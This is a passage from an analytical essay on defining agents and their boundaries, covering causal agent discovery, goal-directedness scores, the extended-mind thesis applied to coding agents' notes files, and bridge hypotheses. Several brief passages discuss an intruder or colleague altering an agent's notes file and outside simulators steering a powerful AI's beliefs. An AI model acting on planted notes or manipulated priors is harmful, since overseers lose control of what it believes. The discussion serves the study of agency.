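The number of experiments also grows quickly with the number of variables. A system with twenty two-valued variables has 380 ordered pairs, and for each pair the other eighteen variables have 262,144 possible settings. Kenton and colleagues mention that faster methods exist. In an online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, one of its authors said that the algorithm cannot yet be run on real systems. The paper's main value, according to this author, is that the experiment could be run in principle, which forces people who make claims about agents to spell out what they mean.

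### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct diagram, with every decision and utility in place, under five assumptions:

1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
2. However the experimenter changes the mechanisms, every agent then chooses optimally in every situation, given what the others do.
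3. Agents break ties between equally good rules in a fixed order, so they never switch without a reason.
4. Terminal edges lead only into the mechanisms of decisions.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

Of the assumptions, Kenton and colleagues worry about the one on connected groups, and they show how the algorithm fails without it. If a human and a robot share a goal, the algorithm merges them into one agent. If one player's choice affects only the other player's payoff, and the first player's own payoff depends on how the other responds, the algorithm mistakes the first player's decision for a chance event.

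They describe the remaining assumptions as more benign, which seems generous. One requires the agent to choose optimally after every possible change, which would be hard for a mouse and which no language model does. The experimenter also needs powers that are hard to get outside a simulation. An engineer can rewrite the coding agent's tests but can't make its users respond to software in any way she likes. And the assumption that only decisions receive terminal edges nearly restates the definition, since it says that only a decision adapts for the sake of its consequences. So the theorem shows that experiments would reveal agents of this kind if there are any, but not whether this is the right kind to look for.

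Finding a decision requires less than recovering the whole diagram. The model must include something the agent cares about, or a step toward it. The experimenter must be able to make a change that would alter the agent's best choice, and the agent must be able to detect that change and respond. But if only these conditions are met, the algorithm may also mark some things as decisions that are not.

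### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on whenever the room gets cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, do adapt, so the combination is an agent.

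Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. A policy frozen after training will not change if its actions start having different effects. Training in an environment where its actions had those effects from the start would have produced a different policy. The training process therefore counts as an agent, but the trained policy by itself generally does not.

If the tests used to train the coding agent had rewarded short code instead of correct code, training would have produced weights that generate short code. The system that responds to the tests therefore includes the learning algorithm and the training runs, which may have finished months before the user typed anything. This extends the agent's boundary back in time, whereas the previous account drew it only in space, and it is not obvious how far back it should go.

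A commenter in the online discussion asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. A co-author answered that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. The co-author contrasted such cases with what might be called "proper agents", which adapt by themselves; humans would qualify, but an ant probably would not. Roman Leventov, another participant, objected that most people think of an agent as a physical system, and that it is strange to call a system combined with its history an agent.

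Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, give a rival definition that does not depend on how a machine came to exist. They ask whether one can consistently interpret the machine's internal states as beliefs about the hidden states of a decision problem. This definition also has awkward cases, because even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which it acts on the world.

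Which definition is more useful depends on the purpose. It makes sense to look at what training rewarded when predicting what a trained model will pursue. But someone deciding which machine to switch off can do little about a training run that has already ended.

### Adapting without retraining

A frozen policy can still change its behavior. A language model's weights are fixed while it works, but its behavior depends on its context, which fills up with the results of its earlier actions. So the model might pass the test without retraining.

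An appendix to *Discovering Agents* shows how to represent this. A gambler picks an arm of a slot machine, sees the payoff and picks again. The rule for the second pick depends on what happened on the first. If we remove the first round from the graph, its influence becomes a direct arrow from the machine's payoff rule to the gambler's choice rule. We can treat successive trials in a model's context the same way, and the same arrow appears if earlier results change later choices appropriately.

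The most direct evidence comes from *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026). People and language models saw one of four nonsense words at a time, answered "left" or "right", and learned how much money the answer had earned. At certain points all the correct answers reversed without warning. After one error, a subject who understands the reversal can answer the other words correctly before seeing them under the new rules. In some sessions both people and models did this. Right after the first error, people recovered to over 90% accuracy and models to about 80%.

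Those percentages overstate how well both groups did, because Zeng and Wang selected the sessions by performance on that same trial. How often accuracy recovered abruptly is more informative. Abrupt recovery was less common in models than in people, and more common in larger models. In the open models that Zeng and Wang later trained on similar sequences, it occurred in 16.2% of sessions before the training and 76.1% afterwards. In the other sessions accuracy recovered gradually, which also counts as adaptation because the definition of agency doesn't require adaptation to be fast.

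Earlier and more specialized models did worse. In *Reflection-Bench* (2024), every model tested failed to detect that the better of two options switched in a regular pattern, and kept making the same mistakes. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments. After the rewards reversed, Centaur on average shifted only weakly away from the previously rewarded option, and in some runs it did not shift at all.

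A model's written reasoning also affects its actions. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a log file was locked. Moving the file broke a rule if it was locked and helped with the task if it was not. Without written reasoning, the small model Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 4 of 114 pairs and the unlocked file in only 18, so it made little use of the difference. In another set, the lock changed partway through. The model moved the file in 17 pairs when it was currently locked and in 4 when it was currently unlocked, so it was acting on the old information. When the researchers supplied written reasoning, the model's action largely followed it, even after the lock had changed.

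Newer systems adapt to far less familiar conditions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a set of small interactive games in which the player must work out the goal and what the actions do. A player can't make progress unless its choices depend on what its actions do. When the test appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. By October, according to *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), language-model agents were rapidly approaching human performance on interactive tests.

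So language models can pass the adaptation test without retraining, although smaller ones do so unreliably. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that if nobody tells an agent which environment it is in, whatever it knows about that environment must be in its memory. The weights of a frozen model can't store anything new, so the memory has to be the context and whatever feeds it. The context window is then part of what adapts, because the same weights with an empty context would go back to doing what they did before. In the Markov-blanket picture, it was natural to treat the window as the agent's senses instead. There is a similar case for counting a notes file that carries lessons from one session to the next as part of what adapts.

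Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, measured how much a frozen model can gain this way. They gave Qwen3.5-9B series of related tasks in four settings, one of which was a single code repository. Keeping records of earlier attempts in the context raised its average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, and updating the weights as well raised it to 51.6%. The settings did not change, so these gains show learning and not a response to altered consequences. They still suggest that much of a working agent's adaptation can take place outside its weights.

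Whether an agent passes the test across many different changes also depends on what it has learned. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025) found that supplying language-model agents with a causal model of an unfamiliar environment was critical to their success where their prior knowledge failed.

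### One agent or two

Some learning systems divide the work between an *actor*, which picks actions, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. In the one-step version that Kenton and colleagues analyze, the critic produces a list of predictions, $Q$. The actor picks an action, $A$, which affects the state of the world, $S$, which determines the reward, $R$. The prediction for the chosen action is $Y$. The actor simply wants $Y$ to be high, while the critic wants it to be accurate and so maximizes

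$$W = -(R - Y)^2$$

If an experimenter changes how actions affect the state, the critic has to revise its predictions or they will be wrong. If the experimenter also holds the critic's rule fixed, the actor behaves as before, because it only follows the critic's advice. The terminal edges connect the actor's decision to $Y$ and the critic's decision to $W$, and no terminal edge joins the two pairs. The algorithm therefore finds two agents.

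A modeller who leaves out the critic and keeps only the action, the state and the reward will find one agent, which influences the state to get reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both this diagram and the more detailed one that includes the critic as accurate. They reject a third, which treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of the environment. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had raised it in correspondence as an apparently reasonable way to model the system. Since the critic's only objective is accuracy, this diagram implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world or its reward, although the actor and critic together plainly are, and a boundary misplaced in this way could make a dangerous system look harmless.

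Kenton later wrote that the presence of agency probably doesn't depend on the level of detail, although the number of agents does. No result yet supported this.

### The choice of variables

The actor and critic are one case of a more general limit, which Kenton and colleagues state. Their algorithms classify the variables they are given, and the classification of each depends on which others are in the model. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its goal. If the model omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it omits only the readings, the blueprint is a decision whose goal is to produce that thermometer. Each description is reasonable, but whether the thermometer is a decision or a goal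 depends on the variables in the model. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, the abstract of the journal version, claims to discover the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

Eisenstat's grasshopper is a problem here too. If each variable describes one small region of space, no variable represents the grasshopper's decision to hop. Somebody has to define that variable first, which means largely identifying the agent before the causal analysis begins. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables that they know how to measure and change, but many different sets of variables fit that advice.

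The modeller must also decide which variables are mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*, notes that the same mouse can be represented with or without mechanism variables. The algorithm finds an agent in only one version. In the online discussion, a co-author of *Discovering Agents* replied that repeated games provide a natural division, as with the gambler. That helps, but someone still has to decide what counts as a round. If each trial in a language model's context is a round, the model's rule changes from round to round and the model passes the test. If the entire session is one round, the model starts every round with the same weights and an empty context, so its rule never changes and it fails.

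### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The algorithms also return only a yes or a no, however weakly a system adapts. MacDermott and colleagues replace this with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better one can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with whatever level of competence fits best, than by guessing at random.

In their version of the mouse example, the mouse can see where the cheese is. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because its behavior is just as predictable from the goal. The score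 is always zero for a goal the system can't affect.

MacDermott and colleagues then measured the goal-directedness of policies in a small grid world with a cliff. Policies that acted at random more often scored lower, as they should. Making the task easier also lowered the score, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of pursuing a goal. The best policy scored 37.8 for pursuing the reward it was given when there was one goal square, and 18.9 when there were four. But when the researchers let the method search for whichever goal best explained the behavior, the score stayed between about 32 and 35, because the policy always headed for the nearest squares and so appeared to be pursuing only those.

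Unlike the adaptation test, this score can be high for a frozen policy with no training process attached, since it depends only on what the policy does. It also needs no mechanism variables. But it doesn't use interventions, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference takes them into different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, may fix this. The score also depends on which outcomes one measures. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so scoring a language model on producing the text it produces would mean little.

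Others have developed related measures. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) asks whether a policy is close to optimal for many reward functions that give reward only rarely. This measure is simpler to compute. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's intentions in terms of its reasons for making a decision, and uses the definition to infer language models' intentions from their behavior. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests in altered environments with probes of a model's internal representations.

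Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability, with

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

A weak model can score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using height measurements that were off by about 10% but could be repeated without limit. Everitt and colleagues first tested how well each model estimated the height of a single block, and calculated from this how tall its towers should be. Most of the models, which dated from spring 2025 or earlier, fell short of that height because they stopped measuring too soon when measuring was part of a larger task. Encouraging prompts helped only a little.

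To apply the formula, one has to know which abilities are the model's own. A model might well estimate heights better with a notes file where it can record its measurements. If the file counts among the model's abilities and the model never opens it, the model scores lower than if the file counts as part of the environment.

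## The boundary as set by cognitive function: the extended mind

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that a person's notebook can be part of that person's mind if it does what memory does. On this account, function determines where a mind ends, so a mind need not end at the skull. Clark was more convinced of this than Chalmers, according to a footnote that lists the authors "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis".

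### The parity principle

Their opening example is Tetris, the computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can imagine a shape rotated or press a button to rotate it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio estimated that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds to imagine and about 300 to make with the button, including the time to select the button. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. They call this an *epistemic action*, one that changes the world to make a mental task easier.

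Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. We would presumably count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The computer does the same job when the player presses the button. Excluding the computer because it is outside the skull would beg the question, since the argument is about whether the skull is the boundary.

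Under the *parity principle*, a part of the world is part of a cognitive process when it functions during a task as a process that we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head. The coding agent takes epistemic actions all the time, for example when it runs a few lines of code to see what they print instead of working out the answer. By the parity principle, the terminal is then part of the agent's cognitive process, at least while the code runs.

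### Otto and Inga

The other half of the argument concerns beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and goes to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook.

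"The Extended Mind" adds a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inward but mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street, so he walks there. The two men go to different places because they believe different things, and the only difference between them is in their notebooks.

Clark and Chalmers object to saying that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook. They think this adds a pointless step to every explanation of what he does, like explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

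Four features make Otto's case convincing, in their view:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers regard the first three criteria as crucial. They have doubts about the fourth, that the person consciously endorsed the information in the past, because people can perhaps acquire beliefs they never endorsed, either subliminally or when someone tampers with their memory.

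### Coupling and constitution

The extended-mind thesis holds that some tools are parts of minds. This is stronger than the claim that minds depend on tools, which hardly anybody disputes, because we can depend on something that isn't part of us, as a diver depends on an air tank.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in 2001 that Clark and Chalmers move too easily from coupling to constitution. A notebook and a brain may be *coupled*, meaning that each affects the other, but even quick and reliable coupling doesn't imply that the notebook partly *constitutes* the mind, meaning that it is part of the mind.

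Clark and Chalmers describe a coupled system as a two-way interaction in which removing the external part lowers competence. The fan that cools the coding agent's processor comes close to fitting this description, though nobody thinks it is part of the agent's reasoning. The fan spins faster when the processor works harder, and if the fan stops, the processor slows down and the agent does worse.

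The parity principle correctly excludes the fan, because a fan inside the skull would not be thinking either. A defender can therefore reply that coupling was never meant to be enough, and that the external part must also have a cognitive function. But then the dispute is about which functions are cognitive. To decide that, the principle relies on what we would say if the process were in the head, and people who disagree about Otto may disagree about that too.

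Adams and Aizawa hold that cognition involves content that does not derive from anyone's conventions, whereas the marks in Otto's notebook have meaning only because people agree on how to read them. This criterion is hard to apply to a language model, since philosophers dispute whether even its internal states have such content. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) uses causal role instead. Sentences in a language agent's memory can be true or false, and their presence helps cause what the agent does, so on Jerry Fodor's theory of mind they qualify as its beliefs and desires. Someone who accepts this can hardly exclude a notes file just because it is text.

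### The embedded alternative

Robert Rupert argues that the mind depends heavily on its surroundings but stays inside the organism. He argues that this *embedded* view explains the same behavior without extending the mind's boundary, and that it accounts for differences between notebooks and human memory. For instance, people who have memorized one set of word pairs find it harder to learn new partners for the same words, whereas the old entries in Otto's notebook don't make new ones harder to write.

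Many defenders of extension no longer insist on similarity. According to *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), "second wave" theorists hold that a tool can extend the mind by complementing the brain, doing something the brain does badly. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes memory systems for language models in a similar way. An external store replaces recalling something with the easier task of finding and recognizing it, so the store helps because it differs from what is inside the model. This seems a fair answer to Rupert's point about word pairs. But it weakens the parity principle, and complementing the processor may be too loose a test, since the fan also does something the processor can't do for itself.

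The choice between the two views matters little for some purposes. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026), which is about people who think with the help of chatbots, argues that even if the chatbot is mere scaffolding, a company that disrupts someone's reasoning in this way owes a justification. But whether the coding agent modified itself when it edited its notes depends on which view is right.

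### How far a mind could spread

Critics ask what else could be part of a mind if a notebook can. Clark and Chalmers raise the question themselves and answer that it is a matter of degree. A personal organizer qualifies if its owner rarely acts without it, and less clearly if the owner often answers "I don't know" without checking it. A waiter at a favorite restaurant might hold a customer's beliefs about which dishes the customer likes. Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail on several counts, unless its user was unusually reliant on it, skilled and trusting.

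A coding agent with a search tool can now reach the web at any time with one command, and may well accept what it finds. If the first three conditions in "The Extended Mind" (1998) are enough for belief, such an agent comes close to believing a large part of the internet before reading it. The fourth condition blocks this result because the agent never endorsed those pages. Clark and Chalmers were least sure of that condition, but they can't easily drop it.

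### Hohwy and Clark on blankets

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy tried to settle where the mind ends by using a Markov blanket, the set of variables that screens a system's inside off from its outside. He places the blanket at the body's sensory receptors on the input side and mainly in the spinal cord on the output side, where the brain's predictions about the body go out to drive movement. In his view, anything beyond the blanket, including a notebook, affects the mind only as a cause of sensations. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (2017), Clark replied to Hohwy's three objections to counting a notebook as part of the mind.

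On Hohwy's theory, minds work by reducing prediction error, the mismatch between what they expect to sense and what they do sense. He doubts that notebooks play any part in this. Clark imagines aliens that store some memories as fixed images, which they have to interpret afresh at each recall, much as they interpret what they see. A stored image predicts nothing, yet we would surely count it as part of the alien's memory. Clark concludes that a part of a mind need not work the way the whole does. The example also helps answer Rupert, because it suggests that the quirks of human recall are not essential to memory.

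Hohwy also says that the boundary should enclose whatever reduces error over the long run. A gun may help someone deal with a tiger, but on average and over time the system that lasts is probably just the organism. Clark responds with the example of a caterpillar, which changes its body, its food and its way of moving when it becomes a butterfly. No single blanket encloses it throughout its life, but it is still one animal. He thinks people are similar, since they take up and drop tools as they learn.

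The remaining objection is that if Otto's notebook is both part of his mind and something his mind represents, there must be two overlapping agents, one with the notebook and one without. Clark compares the notebook to a blind person's cane, which marks the edge of what the person can sense while they are using it and becomes another object in the world when they lose it. The comparison doesn't fully answer the objection, because the cane has its two roles at different times, while Otto can rely on his notebook and notice that it is nearly full at the same time. A better reply may be that people also have beliefs about their own brains, and nobody concludes from this that their brains are outside their minds.

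Clark makes a good case that no one blanket is privileged. But his argument also means that blankets can't be used to support the extended mind. He describes experiments in which Botox injections, which stiffen the face, slowed people's reading of emotional sentences. Clark says we can't settle whether the face is part of the reading process or only supplies input to it by asking whether the face is inside the blanket, since there are many blankets and we would first have to decide which one matters. He thinks that choice depends on the purposes of whoever is doing the explaining.

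### Nested boundaries

Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019), in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, want Markov blankets to do more than that. They start from the common-sense idea that a mind meets the world in perception and action. Chalmers had presented this idea as a serious challenge to his own extended mind thesis. *3. The Markov Blanketed Mind*, a post about Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's book, quotes him as saying that "what precedes perception and what follows action is not truly mental". Otto has to look at his notebook, so the notebook seems to come before perception and therefore to be outside his mind.

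Kirchhoff and Kiverstein accept the idea and use Markov blankets to make it precise. They conclude that the mind's boundary is nested, with smaller systems inside larger ones, and that it sometimes includes objects in the environment. If we draw the boundary around Otto's body, reading the address is perception. If we draw it around Otto and his notebook, reading the address happens inside the system. This larger system perceives when Otto hears about the exhibition and acts when he walks to the museum. Each boundary consists of perception and action, so Chalmers's premise doesn't rule out the larger one.

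"The Extended Mind" (1998) had already said that, for the combined system of Otto and his notebook, looking something up is not perception. The blanket adds a condition that this system could fail. Everything that passes between the system and the rest of the world must go through the system's own senses and actions. If a neighbor writes in the notebook while Otto is asleep, information has reached the inside by another route, which Critch calls infiltration.

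Kirchhoff and Kiverstein say that their criteria, unlike rival marks of the cognitive, don't beg the question. Marco Facchin disagrees and says it is circular to use Markov blankets to decide whether minds extend. Someone has to choose the internal states before identifying any blanket, and for Otto that means first deciding whether the notebook is one of them.

### Language models with notebooks

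Philosophers and engineers now apply these ideas to AI. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's context window to working memory, its weights to long-term knowledge, and the harness's storage to a notebook. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) reports that much simpler reinforcement-learning agents, with a range of capacities and algorithms, also used their environment as memory, though none did so on purpose. It concludes that memory can span the usual boundary between agent and environment.

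Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, built a test case called Digital Andy. It combines an OpenAI model with a database of 58 of Clark's publications. When a user asks a question, an app searches the database for passages similar in meaning and adds them to the prompt. The base model had no information about Clark's cat, Lolo, but it answered correctly when the app searched the database paragraph by paragraph.

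The database may be redundant, which raises a doubt about whether Digital Andy is an extended system, as Otto is. If prompted to impersonate Clark, the model could say who Otto was without searching the database. Smart and colleagues compare this to a version of Inga who knows the address but looks it up in a notebook anyway. They think that if the notebook guides her on that occasion, it doesn't matter that she could have managed without it. It would matter if the model ignored what the search returned, but Digital Andy's answers suggest that it did not.

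The other doubt is about control. Otto opens his own notebook, whereas the app does the searching for Digital Andy. The app also receives the question and delivers the answer, so one could just as well call the model part of an extended app. For this reason the paper concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended system, though its authors don't all agree that the point is so important. The doubt doesn't apply to newer models that choose when to search or call a tool. Smart and colleagues compare a model that sends a calculation to mathematical software with a person who chooses to use a calculator. The doubt doesn't apply to the coding agent either, because the agent itself requests the command that opens its notes.

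Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, approach the same question as engineers and read two of Otto's conditions, constancy and easy access, partly as a limit on delay. Suppose memory may take up at most a fraction $\beta$ of an agent's running time, each reasoning step takes $r$ seconds and each lookup takes $c$ seconds. The number of lookups the agent can afford per step is then

$$f_{\max} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta} \cdot \frac{r}{c}$$

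With $\beta = 0.1$ and one-second steps, a store inside the agent's process allows about 953 lookups per step. A cloud database allows 0.36, so the agent can't check it at every step. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that only the fast store is clearly eligible to be *working* memory. By this measure, Otto's notebook, which takes seconds to consult, counts as long-term memory.

Speed makes a store eligible, they say, but the agent must also use it. Their best example is ordinary code that checks the store before every action to see whether the agent has already done the same thing. The code guarantees that the store is consulted, but the model doesn't control the consultation, which is the objection Smart and colleagues raised to Digital Andy. So automatic checks that help a store meet Otto's conditions can make it fail the test of control.

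The conflict depends on what we count as the agent. If the agent is the model alone, something else looks things up for it. If the agent includes the harness, it looks things up for itself, much as memories come to Inga without her deciding to fetch them. Clark and Chalmers didn't face this problem because Otto's body was an obvious core to which the notebook could be added. The coding agent has no obvious core, so we would also have to decide whether to start from its weights, one running instance or a character it plays.

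### Otto's conditions and the notes file

If the model is the core, a notes file that it writes in one session and rereads in the next may always be available. But the first condition also requires the agent to consult the file, as Otto routinely consults his notebook. Khan and Lipizzi gave models a trip-planning task with a context window too small to hold everything. Without a memory store, the models recalled none of five facts at the end. With one, they recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 on average. They wrote as many as 17 items to the store but read from it only once per run, and every fact they missed was in the store.

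Easy access is less of a problem, as long as the file is well organized. Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, had GPT-4o-mini look up items in stores of different sizes. With 500 items in random order, it typically had to read 21 pages to find the right item, compared with one page when it had an index.

The evidence on automatic trust is mixed. When Mainen shuffled the index of the 500-item store, the model followed it to the wrong pages, and its accuracy fell to 58%, from 94% with a correct index. Twin Otto behaves in much the same way. But when the store contained encyclopedia entries on familiar subjects, the model tended to skip the lookup and answer from its training. A coding agent might similarly trust its notes about a project's odd folder structure but overlook its notes about a popular programming library.

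It is also unclear whether an agent *should* trust its notes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that human users ought to check what a language model tells them, so a model they use well is "consulted, not extended". The same reasoning applies to a file that an intruder could have altered. A careful agent would verify what it reads there, and by the third condition this would weaken the case for counting the file as part of its mind.

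As for past endorsement, the agent wrote the notes, presumably because it accepted their contents. The fourth condition includes the word "consciously", but nobody can currently tell whether a language model endorses anything consciously, so it seems best to drop the word. The harder problem is that other people can edit the file.

Clark and Chalmers say that the mere possibility of tampering doesn't disqualify a notebook, since a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. They ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped in, but decline to give a general answer. Such entries are unusual for Otto but routine for a coding agent, whose users correct and add to its notes, often with good reason.

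Suppose the agent has written in a file that the tests need a certain version of Python, and overnight a colleague adds a line saying that nobody may touch the payments code. In the morning the agent will read and act on both lines. If only the first three conditions are required, both lines count as the agent's beliefs, so the colleague gave the agent a new belief by saving the file, before the agent had read the new line. If the fourth is also required, only the first line is already a belief, and the second is a message the agent has yet to receive. The boundary then runs between two lines of the same file, and one would need the edit history to find it.

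Once the agent has read the colleague's line and decided to keep it, the line arguably meets the fourth condition too. Deleting either line would then be more like removing a memory than withholding a message. Clark and Chalmers made a similar point about people, writing that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. If several agents work from the same notes, one deletion could change what all of them believe.

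## The boundary as part of the agent's hypothesis: bridge rules

An embedded agent has to work out where it ends from the inside, whereas the accounts so far rely on an outside observer to decide. Suppose the agent has an excellent theory of physics, which describes particles and fields but doesn't mention a camera, a motor or a context window. To predict its own observations, the agent also has to work out which part of the world produces them, and it has to know which part carries out its actions. A *bridge rule* states this correspondence. If the agent assigns the rule a probability and can revise it, the rule is a *bridge hypothesis*, and the boundary is then part of what the agent can be wrong about.

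The coding agent faces a small version of this. When failing tests that it saw earlier no longer appear in its context window, the project may have changed so that the tests now pass, or the harness may have shortened the text and dropped those lines. The second explanation is about how information about the project reaches the agent, not about the project itself.

The general problem takes its name from *Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger, 2020). The problem is how to learn from data by a method that treats the learner, its inputs and its conclusions as physical parts of the world it is learning about. AIXI doesn't do this because it is a dualistic agent.

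### Cai's two hypotheses

An imaginary agent called Cai, from Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), shows why the bridge matters. Cai receives a sequence of colors (cyan, yellow and magenta) and has to predict what comes next:

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY ????

Cai assumes it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid. Every tile is white, black or gray and changes according to the tiles directly beside it. Cai takes the four colors in each group to be its view to the south, west, north and east at one moment. The view to the north is cyan in the third group and yellow in the other three.

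Hypothesis A has a simple bridge, in which cyan always means black, yellow means white and magenta means gray. The northern tile must then have turned from white to black and back, and the hypothesis needs laws of physics that account for this. Under these laws, neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white one and a gray one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.

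Under Hypothesis B, neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades and nothing else happens. The complication is instead in the bridge rule, under which a gray tile to the north looks cyan to Cai when it should look magenta. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen, but they predict different colors from here on.

An agent that weighs hypotheses by description length adds the two parts together. Suppose, purely for illustration, that A takes 40 bits for its physics and 5 for its bridge, while B takes 25 and 15. The totals are 45 and 40. With AIXI's weighting by length, Cai should favor B by

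$$\frac{2^{-40}}{2^{-45}} = 2^5 = 32 \text{ to } 1$$

This result depends on giving physics bits and bridge bits the same weight. If bridge bits didn't count, the odds would favor B by $2^{15}$, or 32,768, to 1. If each bridge bit counted double, the totals would be 50 for A and 55 for B, and the odds would favor A by 32 to 1.

Bensinger describes two extremes. An agent with no limit on the complexity of its bridges can believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each of the apricot's atoms to some complex experience. An agent that demands the simplest possible bridge will conclude that the world is made of objects shaped just like its own mental states, because its bridge can then be the rule that whatever it experiences exists. Penalizing complexity equally in the world model and the bridge solves the apricot problem, since a bridge that has to list every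 experience separately is about as long as the list.

Bensinger argues against building in one bridge as an axiom to avoid the issue, because the designers don't know for certain how an AI's perceptions arise from physics, and preventing the AI from revising the bridge would not make it correct. The AI's hardware may also change. An AI that examined its own transistors under a microscope would see high and low voltages, but would still need to find out which corresponds to a 1 in its data.

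### What bridges cost a dualistic agent

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel argue that a dualistic agent cannot handle bridges well, however much computing power it has. Every hypothesis such an agent considers must end in its own observations, so it can never consider the laws of physics alone. They expect the bridge to take more bits to specify than the laws themselves. This undermines the reason for preferring simple hypotheses, that the world seems to follow simple laws. It also means that the agent starts out thinking it is about as likely to be a random clump of dust in outer space as a robot, because a bridge to the dust is about as easy to specify.

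A defender of AIXI can reply that the agent has to learn the bridge only once. AIXI predicts by *Solomonoff induction*. If the correct bridge takes a thousand bits to specify, the agent makes at most about a thousand bits' worth of bad predictions before it does as well as a rival that knew the bridge from the start. A camera supplies far more than a thousand bits of data every second.

Kosoy and Appel answer that learning time in practical algorithms can grow much faster than description length. In one standard guarantee for a learner choosing among slot machines, the time required grows with the square of its initial uncertainty in bits. An agent rewarded only for entering the right password has 10,000 possibilities to try if the password has four digits and 100 million if it has eight.

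The password is a poor model of a bridge, though, because a wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong. A wrong bridge would mispredict almost every camera frame, so the agent should detect the error quickly. Their answer is stronger for hypotheses that agree on all the data so far, because past evidence can't distinguish between them.

Suppose somebody throws a towel over a robot's camera for the first time, and every pixel goes black. The robot may have considered a hypothesis in which physics is normal until all the pixels are black, at which point some constant of nature changes. A physicist would find this absurd, because a camera is a complicated object with no special role in the laws of nature, and a law that mentioned one would be very long. But a dualistic agent describes the world by its observations, and "all pixels black" is one of the shortest descriptions available to it. The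 exception therefore adds only a few bits to the hypothesis, and nothing the robot has seen is evidence against it.

A stranger problem involves simulated worlds. Kosoy explained it to Filan in the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), crediting the idea to Paul Christiano. Intelligent beings in a universe with simple laws might want to influence ours. If they know that people here are building a powerful AI, they could simulate what it will see and record the results somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of some electrons. The AI would then have two hypotheses that fit its data. One combines ordinary physics with a long bridge to a particular camera, and the other combines the beings' physics with a short bridge to their records. If the second hypothesis is a hundred bits shorter, the AI will favor it by $2^{100}$ to 1.

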